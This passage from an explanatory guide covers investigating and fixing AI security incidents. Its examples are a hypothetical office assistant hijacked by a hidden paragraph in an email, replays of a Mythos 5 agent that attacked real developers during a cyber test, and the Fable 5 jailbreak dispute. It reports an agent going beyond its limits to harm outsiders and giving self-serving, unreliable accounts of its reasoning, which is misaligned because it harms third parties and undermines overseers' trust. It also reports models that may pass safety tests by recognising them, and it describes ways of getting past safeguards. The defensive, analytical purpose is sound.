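
The company with the office assistant could contain its leak by removing the assistant's permission to send mail outside the company, while leaving search and summaries on. Before changing anything, it should save an exact copy of the assistant to use in the replays.

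To find out who else is affected, investigators should search the company's mail for the same sender or similar text, and the tool logs for any message the assistant sent to a new outside address after reading an outsider's email. The log search is slower, but it can find victims of a reworded attack. Both searches should go back to the release of the first version with the weakness, which may be months before the alarm.

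Searches can also miss things. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. This found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Checking a search against known cases is sensible, but four is a small number, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. As in the test of the mail server's rule, the office team could plant 29 invented leaks in a copy of its logs and check that the search finds them all.

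The number of replays also matters. Suppose the original email works in 12 of 300 attempts on the saved copy, or 4%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as low as 2%. At that rate, if the repair had done nothing, the email would fail 50 times in a row about 36% of the time, but 300 times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. So 50 clean replays are weak evidence that the repair worked, and 300 are strong evidence.

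### Replays that test a proposed cause

A replay shows that the email works without showing why. To test a proposed cause, the team can change one condition, keep everything else the same and see whether the success rate changes. These invented results are for the office assistant:

| Version replayed | Successes in 300 attempts |
|---|---|
| Saved copy, original email | 12 |
| Saved copy, with a hidden paragraph removed from the email | 0 |
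| Original email, with the supplier's previous model | 11 |

The attack needs the hidden paragraph. The supplier's recent update, which the team had suspected, made little or no difference. The assistant was probably vulnerable before the update, so the team has to search further back in the logs.

A misconfigured prompt couldn't have been the whole cause of the agents' misbehaviour in the UK institute's tests, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions. In the runs with the faulty prompt, the challenge looked impossible to solve within the rules, which might have pushed agents towards breaking them.

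Another possibility was that Mythos 5 acted on the assumption that its victims weren't real. It had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. But its reasoning was inconsistent. The project was hosted on GitHub, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent rated it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real".

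Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in October by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Agents on long tasks periodically condense their history into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses to the model's tool calls, so the replays could not harm anybody.

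The attacks did not become rarer as the clarifications accumulated, which suggests that a mistake about the maintainer was not the whole cause. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The last comparison changes only one condition, and a drop from 25 attacks to 3 is far too large to be chance, so the explicit ban clearly affected the model's behaviour. It would still be a poor repair, because three attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true attack rate as high as 31%. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, such a ban would normally appear in the developer's or user's instructions rather than in a summary, and it might work better there.

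In the rest of the experiment, the researchers added clarifications in random sets, so the results can't show how much any single one mattered. They also added the ban on top of all 16, so its effect alone is unknown. Separating two possible causes takes four versions: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. The office team would need this design if it suspected that the hidden paragraph worked only alongside a badly set permission.

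The replays also showed that a model's own account does not reliably predict what it will do. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Asking the repaired office assistant whether it would send a contract to a stranger therefore cannot replace testing it with the email.

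Its explanations were also unreliable. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning because the faulty arguments always favoured continuing with the task. They suspect that training that rewards finished tasks encourages it, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

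To find out whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, the researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5 in 1%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The newer Claude models look much safer, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test. Astra's result is also difficult to interpret, because in 89% of its runs Astra wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

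A repaired office assistant could pass for the same reason. If the test mailbox contains three invented contracts and one suspicious email, the model may treat the task as a test. The team should put the replayed email among several months of ordinary-looking mail.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

People may agree that an attack worked but disagree about how serious it was. One such dispute, over Claude Fable 5, took the widely used model offline for more than two weeks.

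Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers detected risky cybersecurity requests and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. A successful jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give an attacker abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for a small group.

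The tests before launch gave mixed results. SC Media reports that a bounty programme produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could take 400 turns and go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, mostly on simple tasks, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

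The UK institute got much further. It had jailbroken Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and on longer agent tasks within days. According to *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After a US Government Directive*, a post by cozypet on a personal site, Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak. By the earlier formula for hours without a breach, the bounty suggests that similar attackers would need at least 330 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, but it is weak evidence of how long a specialist government team would need.

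The events after the release moved quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

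The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. CNAS says officials heard of similar findings from several other companies.

The government justified the directive on national security grounds. Fortune (2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models, bypassing safeguards against malicious use. The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

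Anthropic complied but objected. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, the company said the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon without specific details of the government's concern. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it cut off all users. It described the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence", and argued that this did not justify withdrawing a model.

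After examining the Amazon report, Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked as a precaution. The classifiers had a deliberately wide "safety margin", so they also stopped requests that were probably harmless.

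This comparison is the best public evidence about the severity, because other testers could repeat it. The government's reported statements give a reason for alarm but don't include a comparable test. Still, Anthropic's comparison measures only the value of the answers in the report. A technique that makes a model find easy vulnerabilities might also make it find hard ones. To check, testers would have to use the technique on problems that weaker models can't solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

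The government's decision seems easier to defend as containment. On 12 June it had a report of a bypass in an exceptionally capable model, and assessing it properly would take time. The UK institute also shut systems down before it understood what had happened. But the institute was stopping its own experiments, while the directive interrupted the work of everyone who relied on either model, including the partners using Mythos 5 for defence. A more limited first step, such as a few days of blocking all requests to find vulnerabilities, might have contained the reported problem with much less disruption.

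Anthropic's fix was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the few answers that got through might contain some information, but not enough to help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It gave no figures for that increase or for how well the classifier stopped variations on the technique.

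The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original bypass was probably less serious than the response to it suggested. The model's return after the repair doesn't show how serious the bypass was, since both sides had reason to want a visible improvement before Fable 5 came back. Anthropic later allowed Fable 5.1 to do some vulnerability discovery that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked, so it apparently decided that part of the wide safety margin was unnecessary.

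### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

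Four scores determine the level. CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and they overlap with Anthropic's:

| Anthropic's axis | What it measures | Closest CNAS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the output is |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | Universality |
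| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with LLMs it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Diffusion, in part |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |
| No separate axis | Whether it works in one exchange, a conversation or a long agent task | Depth |

CNAS's depth axis would have been useful in June. The UK institute's jailbreak became considerably more dangerous when the institute extended it from single exchanges to agent tasks, because a real intrusion takes many steps. Anthropic's breadth score might capture some of that added danger, but a jailbreak could work on many kinds of task and still fail after the first reply.

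Assessors add the four scores to find the level, and can then raise the result but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a severe vulnerability in widely used software, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that increases the total risk when combined with other known jailbreaks. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of SQL injection like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

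Letting assessors raise a level corrects a weakness of adding scores. A jailbreak that gives experts a devastating new ability, but is narrow, laborious and secret, could have the same total as one that gives everyone slight help. Assessors can give the first a higher level. They cannot lower a level, which prevents a company from calculating an awkward result and then arguing for a lower one.

Neither rule protects the scores themselves. Capability gain is especially important because a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0, whatever the jailbreak would have scored elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. Imagine that a jailbreak makes a model find the flaw:

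1. In December 2021, no other tool can find it. The capability gain is large, so the assessors go on to score breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. They could also raise the final level, because the output is a new critical flaw in widely used software.
2. Today, the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the assessors stop there and record CJS-0.

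The model does the same thing in both cases, but only the first gives an attacker something new. Anthropic applied the same logic when it tested the Amazon technique. If weaker models can do everything in the report, the technique's capability gain is at or near zero.

Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do is a sensible way to decide whether withdrawing one model would help, since an attacker could simply use another. It is a worse guide to the overall danger. If ten models could help with the same serious attack, a jailbreak of any one would add little and might receive a low score, yet the public would face more danger than if only one model could help. Log4Shell is an easy case because the scanners that find the flaw also help owners fix it. With other attacks, tools may spread faster among attackers than among defenders.

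Who does the scoring also matters, because a developer that wants to keep its product online has a reason to choose a generous baseline of existing tools. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency instead receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them with variations, and try them on models from several companies before rating them. This is better for disputed cases if the agencies can do it in days. The government could then match its response to the severity, from a patch to checks on users' identities or a full withdrawal.

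The office assistant needs a different scale. A stolen contract doesn't make the thief a better hacker, so the leak would score zero on capability gain even if it ruined a client. The company could replace capability gain with the damage to the people whose documents are exposed, and keep breadth, effort and discoverability. An attack email that works on one folder and is known only to its sender is less urgent than a published one that works on every mailbox.

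### A closing rule for the office assistant

Suppose the team repairs the assistant by adding a filter for incoming mail and a mail server rule that holds messages to new outside addresses until a person approves them. Retesting the original email shows only that the repair stops that email. The attacker knows the email once worked and will probably start by changing its wording.

The team should therefore write a large set of variations of the attack before the repair begins, with different wording, file formats and target documents. It can give half to the developers and keep the rest for the test. The withheld half should contain 300 different variations, since repeats of a few would add little, and should include routes the attacker did not use, such as a calendar invitation.

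A block rate like the one Anthropic reported for Fable 5 would not be good enough for the office assistant. If the repair stopped 99% of hostile emails, an attacker who sent one to each of the 400 employees would have a 98% chance of at least one success, assuming independent attempts. Anthropic could tolerate the answers that weren't blocked because it judged them too vague to help an attacker, whereas a successful email to the office assistant would give the attacker real documents.

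The repair also has to leave the assistant useful. The 300 legitimate requests in the retest should include some that resemble this attack, such as a request to send a signed contract to a client's new lawyer. The team should record how often the mail server requires approval as well as how often the filter blocks a request.

The company could write the following rule before it sees any of the results. The person leading the response may close the incident when:

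1. The original email has worked on the saved copy and failed in all 300 replays on the repaired assistant.
2. None of 300 withheld variations gets a document out with every safeguard on, and at most one does with the mail server's rule off.
3. A specialist who knows how the repair works has spent three days attacking it without obtaining a document.
4. The log search goes back to the first vulnerable version and has found all 29 planted leaks, and the company has told every client whose documents left.
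5. The assistant has wrongly refused none of 300 legitimate requests.
6. The team has added the original email and a selection of the variations to the weekly regression tests.

For attacks like those in the set, condition 2 gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate of 1% with every safeguard on and about 1.6% with the mail server's rule off. The test is also run without the rule because, with it on, the system could pass even if the filter did nothing. The specialist in condition 3 covers some of what the set leaves out. The three-day limit is arbitrary, and a company with more valuable documents should pay for more time.

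Sometimes the original email never reproduces the attack on the saved copy, perhaps because the supplier has changed something or the attack depended on other messages in the mailbox. The first condition is then not met, so the team can't claim to have fixed the cause. It could still restore the assistant without permission to send mail outside the company, and record the incident as unexplained. The head of IT can later review the failed replays and decide whether to accept the risk of restoring that permission.

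If another email causes a document to leak the following month, the team should compare it with the saved attack before opening a new case. If the new email rewords the same hidden paragraph, the repair was too narrow and the team should reopen the old incident. If a thief instead got in with a stolen password, the team would need to start again with a different set of tests.
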